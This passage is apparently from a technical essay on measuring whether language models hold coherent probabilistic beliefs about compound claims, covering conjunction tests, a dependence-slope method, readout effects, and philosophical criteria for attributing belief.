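The model's probabilities for each event and its complement still sum to 1. The law of total probability also holds for B, because all the numbers in that calculation are correct. But the product rule requires P(A and B) to be 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3, and the model gives 4/9. The log-odds residual is 0.47, and a bettor could guarantee a profit of about 4.4 cents per dollar staked. The model also gives "A or B" a probability of only 8/9, although its prompt states that at least one coin landed heads.

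To see the general pattern, define the dependence between A and B as

D = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B).

If a factored model's marginals are correct before and after the tester adds A, its direct answer for the conjunction is ab, while the product rule implies P(A and B). The difference, ab − P(A and B), is −D. The model's direct answers are therefore too high when A and B are negatively dependent, too low when they are positively dependent, and correct when they are independent. A general tendency to overestimate conjunctions would make the answers too high in all three cases.

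A model that ignored A and left B at 2/3 would satisfy the product rule, because 2/3 × 2/3 is 4/9. So factoring produces incoherence only in a model that uses the link between A and B when it updates but ignores that link when asked about both.

### The dependence-slope test

The change of sign suggests a test that needs only the model's answers. The tester writes stories in which D is known, asks for P(A), P(B) and P(A and B) in separate sessions, and calculates the stated dependence, which is the stated P(A and B) minus the product of the stated marginals. The tester then fits a straight line,

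stated dependence = intercept + slope × D.

The slope is 0 for a model that multiplies its marginals, because its stated dependence is zero in every story, and 1 for a model whose answers follow the true joint distribution.

The table shows a fictional model's answers to five stories. Both marginals are 1/2 in each story, and the model gives them correctly. The second story adapts an example from Asadov and colleagues.

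| Story | True P(A and B) | D | Model's P(A and B) | Stated dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two equally likely candidates will win | 0 | −0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Exactly two of four coins landed heads; A and B are about two of them | 0.167 | −0.083 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Two coins, flipped separately | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two coins; a witness who is right 80% of the time says they match | 0.40 | +0.15 | 0.34 | +0.09 |
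| Two lamps on one switch, which is on half the time | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.42 | +0.17 |

The slope is about 0.63, so this model's answers clearly reflect some of the dependence, but not all of it. With more stories, the tester should also look at the individual points, because a model that gets half the stories exactly right and multiplies the separate probabilities in the other half would have a similar slope.

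The intercept captures constant bias. If a model adds 0.05 to every conjunction, the intercept rises by 0.05 and the slope stays the same. Constant bias can be separated from a response to dependence only if the stories cover a wide range of dependence. Paleka and colleagues give an example of two forecasting questions worth combining: whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 election and whether US growth would exceed 3.5% in 2025. The true dependence in such pairs is unknown, and if it were positive and similar in all of them, constant bias would look the same as a response to dependence.

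The marginals should stay the same across stories. In ordinary text, marginals are already a good guide to how much dependence to expect. Asadov and colleagues estimated the total correlation in blocks of four tokens for four diffusion models. In three of them, the total correlation was typically about half of the maximum that the block's marginals allowed, and a formula that used only the marginals predicted the estimates with a typical error of 0.74 to 1.17 bits. A model that had learned a similar rule could get a positive slope without using anything in the story that links A to B. If the marginals are fixed, that rule gives the same answer for every story.

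A slope near 0 might also mean that the model missed the link between A and B altogether. To check this, the tester can ask for P(B given A) in the same stories and calculate a second slope, this time measuring the dependence as P(A) × [P(B given A) − P(B)].

| Slope from "A and B" | Slope from "B given A" | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The answers fit a joint belief |
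| Near 0 | Near 1 | The model uses the link when updating but multiplies for conjunctions, so it breaks the product rule |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The model ignores the link, and its answers can be coherent |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | The model uses the link for conjunctions but does not update on A |

The second row is the clearest sign of factoring. The third is also compatible with factoring, but a model that didn't understand the story would give the same result.

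Asking for P(A given B) is useful too. Asadov and colleagues describe a case with two fair bits that agree with probability 0.9 if one bit is filled in first, and disagree with probability 0.9 if the other is filled in first. The corresponding credences would be 0.5 for both P(A) and P(B), 0.9 for P(B given A) and 0.1 for P(A given B). One order implies that P(A and B) is 0.45 and the other implies 0.05. A tester who averaged the two would get 0.25 and find no dependence, when in fact no single joint distribution fits both conditionals.

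### Written reasoning, noise and lossy readouts

Written reasoning can move the slope in either direction. A model that has never combined A and B may work out the joint probability from the story when asked, which gives a slope of 1. Potash found that all seven of his models handled the source and fault items almost perfectly when every number was in the prompt, and stories about coins and lamps require the same sort of calculation. The opposite can happen if a model writes "0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25" out of habit, even though its activations encode the link. The tester should therefore run the stories both with and without reasoning, and read what the model writes. A slope near 1 is better evidence that the model had already combined A and B if it answers without reasoning.

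When D is known exactly, noise in the answers makes the estimated slope less precise but does not bias it. If the noise in each stated dependence has a standard deviation of 0.05, twenty stories spread like the five above give a standard error of about 0.06, which is easily small enough to distinguish a slope of 0 from a slope of 1.

For real forecasting questions D is unknown, so a tester might instead use the dependence implied by the model's own conditionals on the horizontal axis, but this makes noise a bigger problem. If the noise varies as much as the dependence and is unrelated to the conjunction answers, it halves the slope, which makes a joint belief look partly factored. If the tester uses the same answers for P(A) and P(B) on both axes, errors in those answers affect both axes and push the slope up. The tester can avoid this second problem by asking for the marginals twice and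 using one set for each axis.

A lossy readout can also hide a joint belief. Suppose the readout pulls every probability towards 0.5, as in the Bayesian Sampler, with d = 0.1. Marginals of 1/2 don't change, but in stories with those marginals, conjunctions of 0, 0.25 and 0.50 become 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. The slope falls from 1 to 0.8 (in general, to 1 − 2d), and the intercept rises to 0.05. A factored model with the same readout would answer 0.30 every time and still have a slope of 0. The tester can estimate the effect by asking about single events with known probabilities, such as drawing a red ball from an urn. If those answers rise by only 0.8 for each unit of true probability, dividing the conjunction slope by 0.8 corrects for the readout.

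Some evidence suggests that a model's stated probabilities leave out information its embeddings contain. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu and Yan (2025) trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the embeddings of open-weight models. The probabilities they recovered were more coherent than those the models reported. Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because the method included the rule that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1. The recovered probabilities were also close to the true ones, which is stronger evidence. But Zhu and Yan tested only an event and its complement, so their results don't show whether embeddings contain dependence between two events.

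A readout can also be wrong. Asadov and colleagues studied two families of diffusion model, Dream and LLaDA. Dream's output at each position predicts the next token, while LLaDA's predicts the token at that position. The researchers measured how much the log-probability of a fixed passage changes with the order in which the model fills in the blanks. This change should be zero. When they deliberately read Dream as if it were LLaDA, it rose from between 0.18 and 0.59 bits to between 6.9 and 8.3 bits. The wrong numbers were plausible enough that someone could have reported them as a finding about the model. To find the right position, the researchers hid tokens they already knew and checked which reading gave those tokens the highest probability.

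Adding A to the prompt can change a model's estimate of B for reasons unrelated to evidence. When Cho and Koshiyama added a single positive sentence to their scenarios, the estimates of the two models they tested rose by 13 to 15 percentage points. A negative sentence lowered them by 7 to 10 points. If A is good news, the estimate of P(B given A) may rise just because the prompt is more positive. A tester can check for this by adding unrelated good news instead of A.

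### What existing results say about factoring

Factoring can't explain complement errors, such as the large first-token errors that Li and colleagues found in Qwen3.8-27B, because A and "not A" concern one proposition. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for incoherent forecasts in general: people query the model about each event independently, and nothing forces the answers to agree. In its example, a forecaster gives 0.40 and 0.50 to two related events, and logic alone shows that at least one forecast is wrong. The two forecasts may rest on different evidence and reasoning. Asking about events separately can therefore produce incoherence even if the model doesn't store its credences about them separately.

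Conjunction error rates also don't show whether tracking is factored. Multiplying the stated marginals cannot produce the 18.8% rate that Imannezhad and colleagues found for GPT-5. It would produce the 0% rates that Cho and Koshiyama found for three models, but so would an accurate joint belief.

Zhu and Griffiths collected answers that suit a slope test, but used them only to check sums that a factored model would also pass. Many of their weather pairs are clearly dependent, such as "icy" and "snowy" or "hot" and "windy", and one pair, "normal" and "typical", is nearly synonymous. English weather records could supply the true dependence for pairs with clear definitions. The stated dependence of "icy and snowy" should then be well above zero if the model has a joint belief, and about zero if it multiplies the marginals. The marginals vary between pairs, so the result would be only suggestive.

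#### The two-stock questions

Incoherence rose when Andrews and Sarkar added joint events for two stocks, which required the model to combine two marginals. This rise is not a clear sign of factoring, because multiplying the stated marginals would not have increased the profit used to measure incoherence.

To see why, let e be the profit from the single-stock answers. This means that changing each of those answers by at most e gives a coherent distribution for each stock. Multiplying the two corrected distributions gives a coherent joint distribution. Now take one joint event, to which a factored model gives aᵢbⱼ, where aᵢ and bⱼ are its stated probabilities for the two ranges. If the corrected probabilities are aᵢ′ and bⱼ′, the difference is

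|aᵢbⱼ − aᵢ′bⱼ′| ≤ aᵢ|bⱼ − bⱼ′| + bⱼ′|aᵢ − aᵢ′| ≤ (aᵢ + bⱼ′)e.

This is at most e as long as aᵢ + bⱼ′ is at most 1. If returns are normally distributed, the most likely of the four ranges has a probability of about 0.34, so the sum would be about 0.68. The answers about joint events then need no larger changes than the single-stock answers did, and the profit stays at e.

The increase must have another cause. The model may use slightly different marginals in each session, in which case the products no longer match the marginals it states elsewhere. Or it may try to estimate the joint probabilities directly. The prompt listed both stocks' returns for the same 60 days, so the model could count the days when both returns were in the given ranges. With 16 combinations, there are fewer than four days per combination on average, and miscounting one day changes the estimate by 1.7 percentage points.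 A model that did this would be using the dependence between the stocks, though imprecisely.

The existing answers could help distinguish these possibilities. We could subtract the product of the marginals from each joint answer to get the stated dependence, then compare it with the dependence in the 60 days of returns. The returns give only a noisy estimate of the true dependence, but if a model multiplies the marginals, its stated dependence should be unrelated to that estimate.

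#### Conjunctions of sub-claims

Potash found that answers on multi-part claims leaned upwards for Claude Haiku 5.5 and downwards for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results look more relevant because some of the questions test the product rule. A model that factors would give answers that are too high when the parts are negatively dependent and too low when they are positively dependent, so we need to know how the parts depended on each other.

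Potash had a model split each claim into logically independent parts, meaning that the truth of one does not settle the truth of another. The evidence can still make the parts dependent. If one source reports on both, learning that it was right about the first suggests that it is careful, which raises the probability that it is right about the second.

This effect is usually small. Suppose both parts start at 0.5 and a single source with no track record reports that both are true. As in the textile plant example, 65% of sources are careful and right 85% of the time, while the rest are right 55% of the time. Each part then has a probability of 0.745. The correct probability that both are true is 0.576, but multiplying gives 0.555, which is too low by 0.08 log-odds. The error grows to 0.20 log-odds if careful and careless sources are equally common and are right 95% and 50% of the time, the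 widest gap in Potash's source items. If the source instead says that one part is true and the other false, the dependence is negative and multiplying gives too high an answer. Reports from different sources, and longer track records, weaken the dependence further.

Gemini's average lean of −0.32 log-odds, on the claims described in words, is larger than the error in either of these examples, even though both examples assume that every pair of reports agrees. Haiku's lean has the sign that factoring would produce if the parts were negatively dependent, but both models answered the same claims, so nothing suggests that Haiku's items were mostly of that kind. Factoring may have contributed to some residuals on individual items, but the averages are poor evidence for or against it.

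These items would not suit the slope test either. If the true dependence typically varied by only 0.02, a slope estimated from twenty items with the same noise as before would have a standard error of about 0.56, too large to distinguish a slope of 0 from a slope of 1.

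## When to credit a model with a belief about a compound claim

### Believing each part but not the whole

Testers often ask models for a yes or no instead of a number, and people often talk about belief as yes-or-no too. A simple way to connect yes-or-no belief with credence is to set a threshold, so that someone believes a claim if their credence in it is at least, say, 0.75. A coherent person can then believe A and believe B without believing "A and B".

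Suppose a raffle has four tickets and one prize, and each ticket is equally likely to win. Let A be "ticket 1 will lose" and B be "ticket 2 will lose".

| Winning ticket | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | true | true |
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A and B each reach the threshold for belief, but their conjunction doesn't. These credences are exactly right for the raffle, and they come from a full joint distribution. So if a model believes two claims but not their conjunction, that doesn't prove that its credences are incoherent or that it uses factored tracking.

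By the same threshold, the person also believes that ticket 3 will lose and that ticket 4 will lose, although one of the four must win. Yes-or-no beliefs can contradict each other even when the credences behind them are coherent. If the threshold is t, the credence in a conjunction of two believed claims can be as low as 2t − 1, so only a threshold of 1 guarantees belief in the conjunction.

A tester who has only yes-or-no answers should look for cases where a model affirms "A and B" but not A. No coherent credences produce this pattern if the same threshold applies to both questions. But yes-or-no answers can hide incoherence. Credences of 0.80 in A and 0.90 in "A and B" break the conjunction rule, yet both lead to a "yes" at any threshold below 0.80.

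### Incoherent beliefs or no beliefs

When a model's probabilities break the rules, we could say that it has irrational beliefs or that it has no beliefs at all. Philosophers disagree about which description is right because they disagree about whether coherence is part of what makes something a belief.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: coherence, accuracy on claims that the model should know, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the state guides what the model does. A state can meet each criterion by degrees, so violating a coherence rule weakens the case for belief but does not rule it out.

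The coherence criterion applies directly to compound claims. A method that reads the model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" must also work for their conjunction, and must give the same result in either order. The conjunction probe that Dies and colleagues trained does badly by this standard, because its readings changed with the order of the claims.

"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" requires coherence partly because it lets us understand the model as seeing the world in roughly one way. If a model gave very different credences to two sentences with the same meaning, we could not say what it believed. But the paper also argues that coherence is not enough, since a state that tracked what is true in some imaginary world would obey every probability rule without being a belief about ours. Accuracy alone is not enough either. In "Still No Lie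 Detector for Language Models", probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, leave coherence out of the definition of credence. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every reply that assents and of every reply that dissents. The credence is

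assent / (assent + dissent).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.48 to assenting replies, 0.12 to dissenting ones and 0.40 to everything else, its credence is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.12), or 0.80. This formula gives a credence for any compound claim that we can put into a question. It doesn't require the credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1. A model with a credence of 0.80 in both would still have credences, but they would be irrational.

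Hofweber and colleagues ask whether rational norms apply to language models at all. They call things to which no such norms apply, such as toasters, arational rather than irrational. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective if they predict text badly, whether or not they are true, so on this view such a model generally has no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make falsity a defect in those states too, and then they can be beliefs.

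If a model aims at truth, an accuracy argument explains why its credences should be coherent. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth however things turn out. The table checks this for the Leeds example by comparing the model's credences, 0.30 for a late train and 0.35 for "rain and a late train", with 0.325 for both. Each pair is scored by the sum of its squared distances from the truth, so lower is better.

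| Outcome | 0.30 and 0.35 | 0.325 and 0.325 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and a late train | 0.9125 | 0.9113 |
| A late train but no rain | 0.6125 | 0.5613 |
| No late train | 0.2125 | 0.2113 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever the weather turns out to be, so a model that aims at accuracy has a reason to prefer it.

This argument shows that incoherence is a fault in a truth-seeking model, but it doesn't explain why a particular model is incoherent. Hofweber and colleagues point out that most models learned from text that contradicts itself, so incoherent answers might mean either that a model has failed to be rational or that it has succeeded in learning its training text. To tell these explanations apart, they suggest training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction.

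The results for Qwen3.8-27B are also a problem for their definition. Li and colleagues measured almost exactly the quantity in the formula and found much more incoherence in it than in the numbers the same model output as its answers. Either Qwen's stated numbers are more coherent than its credences, or the formula does not measure its credences well. The second explanation seems more likely, since both sets of numbers came from the same weights and the same questions.

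### Doubts about the measurements

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that formulas of this kind fail. A model may give some probability to "probably" or "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine 70% on "yes" with 12% on "probably". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave such words out because they treat them as comments on the speaker's own confidence, and whether those comments match the credence is a separate question.

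That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't meet Keeling and Street's second objection. Token probabilities change when the tester rewords a question without changing its meaning, so the formula requires an arbitrary choice of wording. The problem is worse for compound claims, which have more equivalent wordings. A tester can ask about "A and B", "B and A", or whether both are true.

Keeling and Street also criticise methods that treat the frequency of an answer as a credence. The frequency depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the distribution over tokens sharper or flatter before the software draws one. Changing the temperature can create incoherence by itself. Suppose a model answers only "yes" or "no", and at a temperature of 1 says "yes" to A with probability 0.80, to B given A with 0.75, and to "A and B" with 0.60. These numbers satisfy the product rule. At a temperature of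 0.5, the odds of "yes" over "no" are squared, and the three probabilities become 0.94, 0.90 and 0.69. The first two now multiply to 0.85, so the product rule fails although the model's weights are the same. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full distribution. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequencies should reflect credences.

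They conclude that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences. They think researchers who attribute credences to models are making a literal claim about mental states that help to cause behaviour. The most promising argument for such states is that they would best explain some abilities, such as finding a way around a simulated space described in text, but statistical patterns in language might explain these too. Probes show that models contain information about which claims are true, but this information need not take the form of a belief, and a belief-like state need not come in degrees.

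Their case against stated probabilities seems too strong. They argue that because the model draws its answer at random, a stated number can't directly indicate a credence. That is a good reason to distrust a single answer, but a tester can estimate how noisy the answers are, as with any noisy instrument.

### Training a model to be coherent

If incoherence counts against belief, training a model to be coherent might give it beliefs. Betz and Richardson made this argument in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), holding that the pre-trained models of the time were too inconsistent to have beliefs but that suitable training could change this.

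Sixty small models were trained from scratch on an artificial language in which every sentence states how two of 200 objects are ordered. Each model learned from texts by 15 simulated authors who were individually consistent but disagreed with one another. The resulting credences broke several probability rules. Each model then generated texts, starting from sentences to which it assigned very high probability, and trained on them. This made the credences more coherent, although the training objective did not include any probability rule.

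Betz and Richardson next added a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that kept training on their own texts came to accept it and adjusted related credences roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. Without this self-training, models accepted the sentence but became highly incoherent. Betz and Richardson conclude that the self-trained models are epistemic agents, meaning that they hold beliefs and revise them rationally, but at most "noisy Bayesian agents".

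The experiment doesn't support this conclusion for compound claims. Betz and Richardson read a credence by hiding the word for "before" or "after" in one sentence and recording how the model fills the gap, so they couldn't measure a credence in two sentences at once. They tested only whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B), not the product rule itself. A model that ignored every condition would pass this test, so passing is compatible with completely separate credences in A and B.

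*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, September 2026) proposes a definition of understanding, rather than belief, based entirely on coherence. A model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no bettor who can combine bets on at most k logically related claims at the model's prices can guarantee a profit above ε per unit staked. Two claims are enough to test a negation, and three to test a conjunction against its parts. The bettor may also bet on the same claim at the different prices the model gives in different question formats.

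Dragonevskiy limits the bettors because checking a large set of claims for full coherence is computationally intractable in general. He infers that any real system, human or machine, can understand only to a degree. The definition gives a separate score for each word. In the largest model he tested, Qwen2.5-7B, the median profit was 0.000 for claims about capital cities but 0.43 for claims about which of two mountains is higher. In his terms, the model understands "capital of" but not "higher than".

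He then trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to resist the bettor. The profit from negations almost disappeared, but in two of the four runs the model's credences stopped tracking the truth. In one form of this failure, every credence moved to 0.5. Such a model would pass every negation test and so meet the definition of understanding negation perfectly, but its credences would give users no information about which claims are true. Adding a reward for accuracy prevented most of these failures. Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

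The definition has another gap for conjunctions. If two claims are logically unrelated, a model can multiply its credences in them to get its credence in the conjunction, and no bettor can exploit it, even if the evidence links the claims. Learning to be coherent about one kind of claim may also not make a model more coherent about another. The first training experiment covered negations and rewordings, and bettors' profit from conjunctions didn't change by more than chance.

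### One number behind sixteen answers

Another approach is to ask whether crediting a model with a belief helps predict what it will do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this on nine models, including two versions of GPT-5.6. Their cases concerned whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average.

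The model answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases of each kind. It had to give a probability in one question, choose from five levels of likelihood in two, and make a decision in the other 13. Some of these 13 stated a threshold, such as screening the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. Others implied the same threshold by offering a bet that gains two points or loses one, or by saying that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

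Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision j, the probability of "yes" is given by

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z),

where βⱼ is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The stated probability varies randomly around z. After estimating α and β from one set of cases, the researchers inferred z in new cases from some of the answers and predicted the rest. Without the restrictions on the formula the test would mean little, because a single real number can encode any pattern of answers.

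For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% by chance, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. They stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula on two kinds of case and applied it to the third. In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is some of the evidence that Keeling and Street found missing, because it connects what a model says to what it chooses.

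Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions depended on the framing. For example, they often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may still have a degree of belief, but convert it into answers on different scales. If so, a model could have a belief even if it answers 60% and then refuses a bet that is favourable at 60%.

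The result supports crediting capable models with beliefs about single yes-or-no claims, at least for the purpose of prediction. It doesn't show that they store these beliefs. The models were prompted to reason before answering, so a model could estimate the patient's risk from scratch each time and still give answers consistent with a single estimate. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state.

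The result also does not show that a model has beliefs about compound claims. All 16 questions about a case concerned the same claim. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions, but the questions included no second claim that the other number could represent.

### Comparing a latent joint with latent marginals

An extension of this method could test for beliefs about compound claims. The tester would ask about two claims and their combinations, then compare two explanations of the answers, one with a latent joint distribution over the claims and one with only their latent marginals.

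Werewolf is well suited to this. In a game that Smolin and Wilder use as an example, two of eight players are secretly werewolves. One villager is already dead, and a player called Alex knows he isn't a werewolf. That leaves six suspects and 15 possible pairs. Before anyone has said anything revealing, Alex should give Jamie and Casey each a probability of 5/15, or 1/3, of being a werewolf. The probability is 1/15, or about 0.07, that both are werewolves and 9/15, or 0.60, that at least one is.

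Suppose a model in Alex's position gives these answers for Jamie, for Casey and for "at least one". The two explanations predict different answers to questions the tester has held back.

| Held-back question | Latent joint | Latent marginals of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Are both werewolves? | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Is Casey a werewolf, given that Jamie is? | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| A bet that gains 9 points if both are werewolves and loses 1 otherwise | Decline | Accept |

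The bet is worth taking only if the probability is above 0.10, a threshold that lies between the two predictions. Decisions like this are useful for testing whether the model's credence in the compound claim guides its choices as well as the probabilities it states.

The tester could run the comparison with the formula above, replacing z with the probability that each explanation implies for the event. For the explanation based on latent marginals, the tester would multiply the marginals to get the probability of "both" and use Casey's marginal as the probability of "Casey given Jamie".

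The answers used to infer the hidden quantity must include at least one about a compound, because two marginals don't determine the dependence between the claims. Questions in the same format should share the same α and β, whether they concern one player or two. Otherwise, a separate α for "both" could account for the dependence and make the marginals look sufficient. The cases should also include positive dependence, for example games in which two players keep defending each other. The joint distribution has one more free parameter than the marginals, so the tester should compare the two on new cases, where an extra parameter doesn't automatically improve the fit.

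A third explanation worth including is that each claim has its own hidden number and no probability rule connects them. It would predict answers about "both" only from other answers about "both". If this explanation predicts the answers best, the model has a steady attitude to the compound claim that doesn't fit its attitudes to the parts.

### Four verdicts

The possible results lead to four verdicts about a compound claim. In this fictional example, the model always gives Jamie and Casey a probability of 1/3 each. The tester measures its probability for "both" by asking for a number, asking again in other words, and offering a series of bets.

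| Verdict | Probability of "both" from the three measurements | Best explanation of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| A stored joint belief, reported noisily | 0.05, 0.09, 0.06 | Latent joint |
| Stored marginals, with the compound worked out when asked | 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 | Latent marginals |
| A belief that breaks the norms | 0.40, 0.41, 0.39 | A separate number for each claim |
| No stable belief | 0.02, 0.45, 0.20 | None |

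If a model has a noisy joint belief, its errors cancel when the tester averages over wordings, here to 0.07. But the answers would look the same if the model stored no joint distribution and instead worked out the correct one from the game's transcript each time. Showing that the model stored the distribution requires probing and intervening on its internals, as described earlier.

The second row shows the answers of a model that multiplies its marginal credences, which the dependence-slope test would also detect. We could still credit the model with a credence of 0.11 in "both". People believe many things they have never considered, such as that Leeds has fewer than 400 million inhabitants, because they would work it out immediately if asked. The difference between having a belief and being able to form one affects what a model does when nobody asks about the claim. A model with only the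 marginals might choose whom to accuse without considering that Jamie and Casey are unlikely to be working together. The tester can check for this by giving the model decisions that depend on the compound claim, without mentioning the claim in the prompt.

To conclude that a model has a belief that violates the norms of probability, a tester needs to find the same wrong value across different wordings and readouts, and decisions that fit that value. Potash found large persistent residuals in DeepSeek V4-Pro on a few items, which are candidates, but his three wordings were close paraphrases and he did not test decisions. A distorted scale could also produce stable errors. If the model gave 0.40 when the correct joint probability was 0.07 and 0.60 when it was 0.30, its answers would still rise with the correct probability. A latent joint distribution with a separate scale for questions about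 "both" would then predict the answers well, and the error would be in how the model reports the probability.

Hofweber and colleagues would call a norm-breaking belief an irrational credence, while Herrmann and Levinstein would consider it less belief-like than a coherent one. They could agree on all the measurements and still disagree about what to call the state, so a tester should report the measurements as well as the verdict.

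The last row is the clearest case of separate beliefs without a compound one, since the model's answers about Jamie and about Casey are stable but its answers about "both" are not. Before accepting this conclusion, the tester should check that the model understood the question and that another readout doesn't give steadier answers. The conclusion applies only to the claim tested, and the same model might have a stable belief about a different pair of players.

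### Incoherent people

If any incoherence ruled out belief, it would rule out many human beliefs too. In the election study described earlier, people broke the conjunction rule about three times as often as GPT-5, but we don't usually conclude that they had no beliefs about the election. Herrmann and Levinstein say that people are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful, and they apply the same standard to models. Even if Goldstein is right that a next-word predictor can never be ideally rational, that doesn't by itself rule out belief, because people aren't ideally rational either.

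This comparison answers an objection to model beliefs, but it doesn't show that models have them. We have other evidence that people have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein mention that people share an evolutionary and cultural history, act in the world, and plan over long periods. Keeling and Street point out that a model's report of confidence may only imitate how people write, so it is weaker evidence of belief than a person's report. A model's human-like errors could also come from imitation.

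It is unclear how coherent a model's credences must be before it counts as having a belief about a compound claim. Herrmann and Levinstein cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that "beliefs" that fit with nothing else aren't really beliefs, but neither he nor they set a minimum. It is useful to credit a model with a belief about "A and B" if doing so predicts its behaviour better than crediting it only with beliefs about A and about B, and this can serve as a workable minimum.

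### The model or the conversation

A belief could belong to a model's weights, which every conversation shares, or to a single conversation and everything written in it so far. Smolin and Wilder compared these possibilities using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases of each kind, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning without stating a probability, then continued each piece five times and asked for one. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict those that followed another, so some of the belief seems to come from the weights.

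This affects any test that uses separate sessions. Suppose the model's reasoning in one conversation suggests that Jamie and Casey are working together, and the model gives a probability of 0.60 that Jamie is a werewolf and 0.50 that both are. In another conversation, its reasoning includes no such link, and it gives 0.30 and 0.05. Each pair of answers is coherent, but a tester who took the answer about Jamie from the second conversation and the answer about both from the first would get 0.30 and 0.50, which break the conjunction rule.

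The tester can avoid this by copying one piece of reasoning into several conversations and asking a different question in each. The answers then share that reasoning, but the model can't adjust one to fit another. If the incoherence disappears, the credences are coherent within each conversation and conflict only between conversations. If it remains, differences in the earlier reasoning can't be the cause.

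Some of the conflict between a model's credences in different conversations may come from how models learn. In an example from Dragonevskiy, one author always asserts a claim and another always denies it. Each has a recognisable style but writes in the other's style 30% of the time. A perfect predictor of their texts would give the claim a probability of 0.70 after a prompt in the first author's style and 0.30 after a prompt in the second's. Both are correct predictions about the text. But when a user asks about the claim, the user's style is no evidence for or against it, and someone could buy a bet on the claim from the model at 0.30 and sell it back at 0.70. Dragonevskiy argues that more text or a larger model would not help, because the training objective never compares the two contexts. Further training that does compare them can reduce the conflict, as it did in his experiments.

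This predictor's two credences are incoherent if both belong to the model, but not if each belongs to a separate conversation. Attributing credences to conversations is more useful for predicting what a model will do next in a given chat, while attributing them to the model is more useful for judging a system that answers many users. Smolin and Wilder also mention an intermediate possibility, that the belief belongs to a persona the model can adopt in many conversations.
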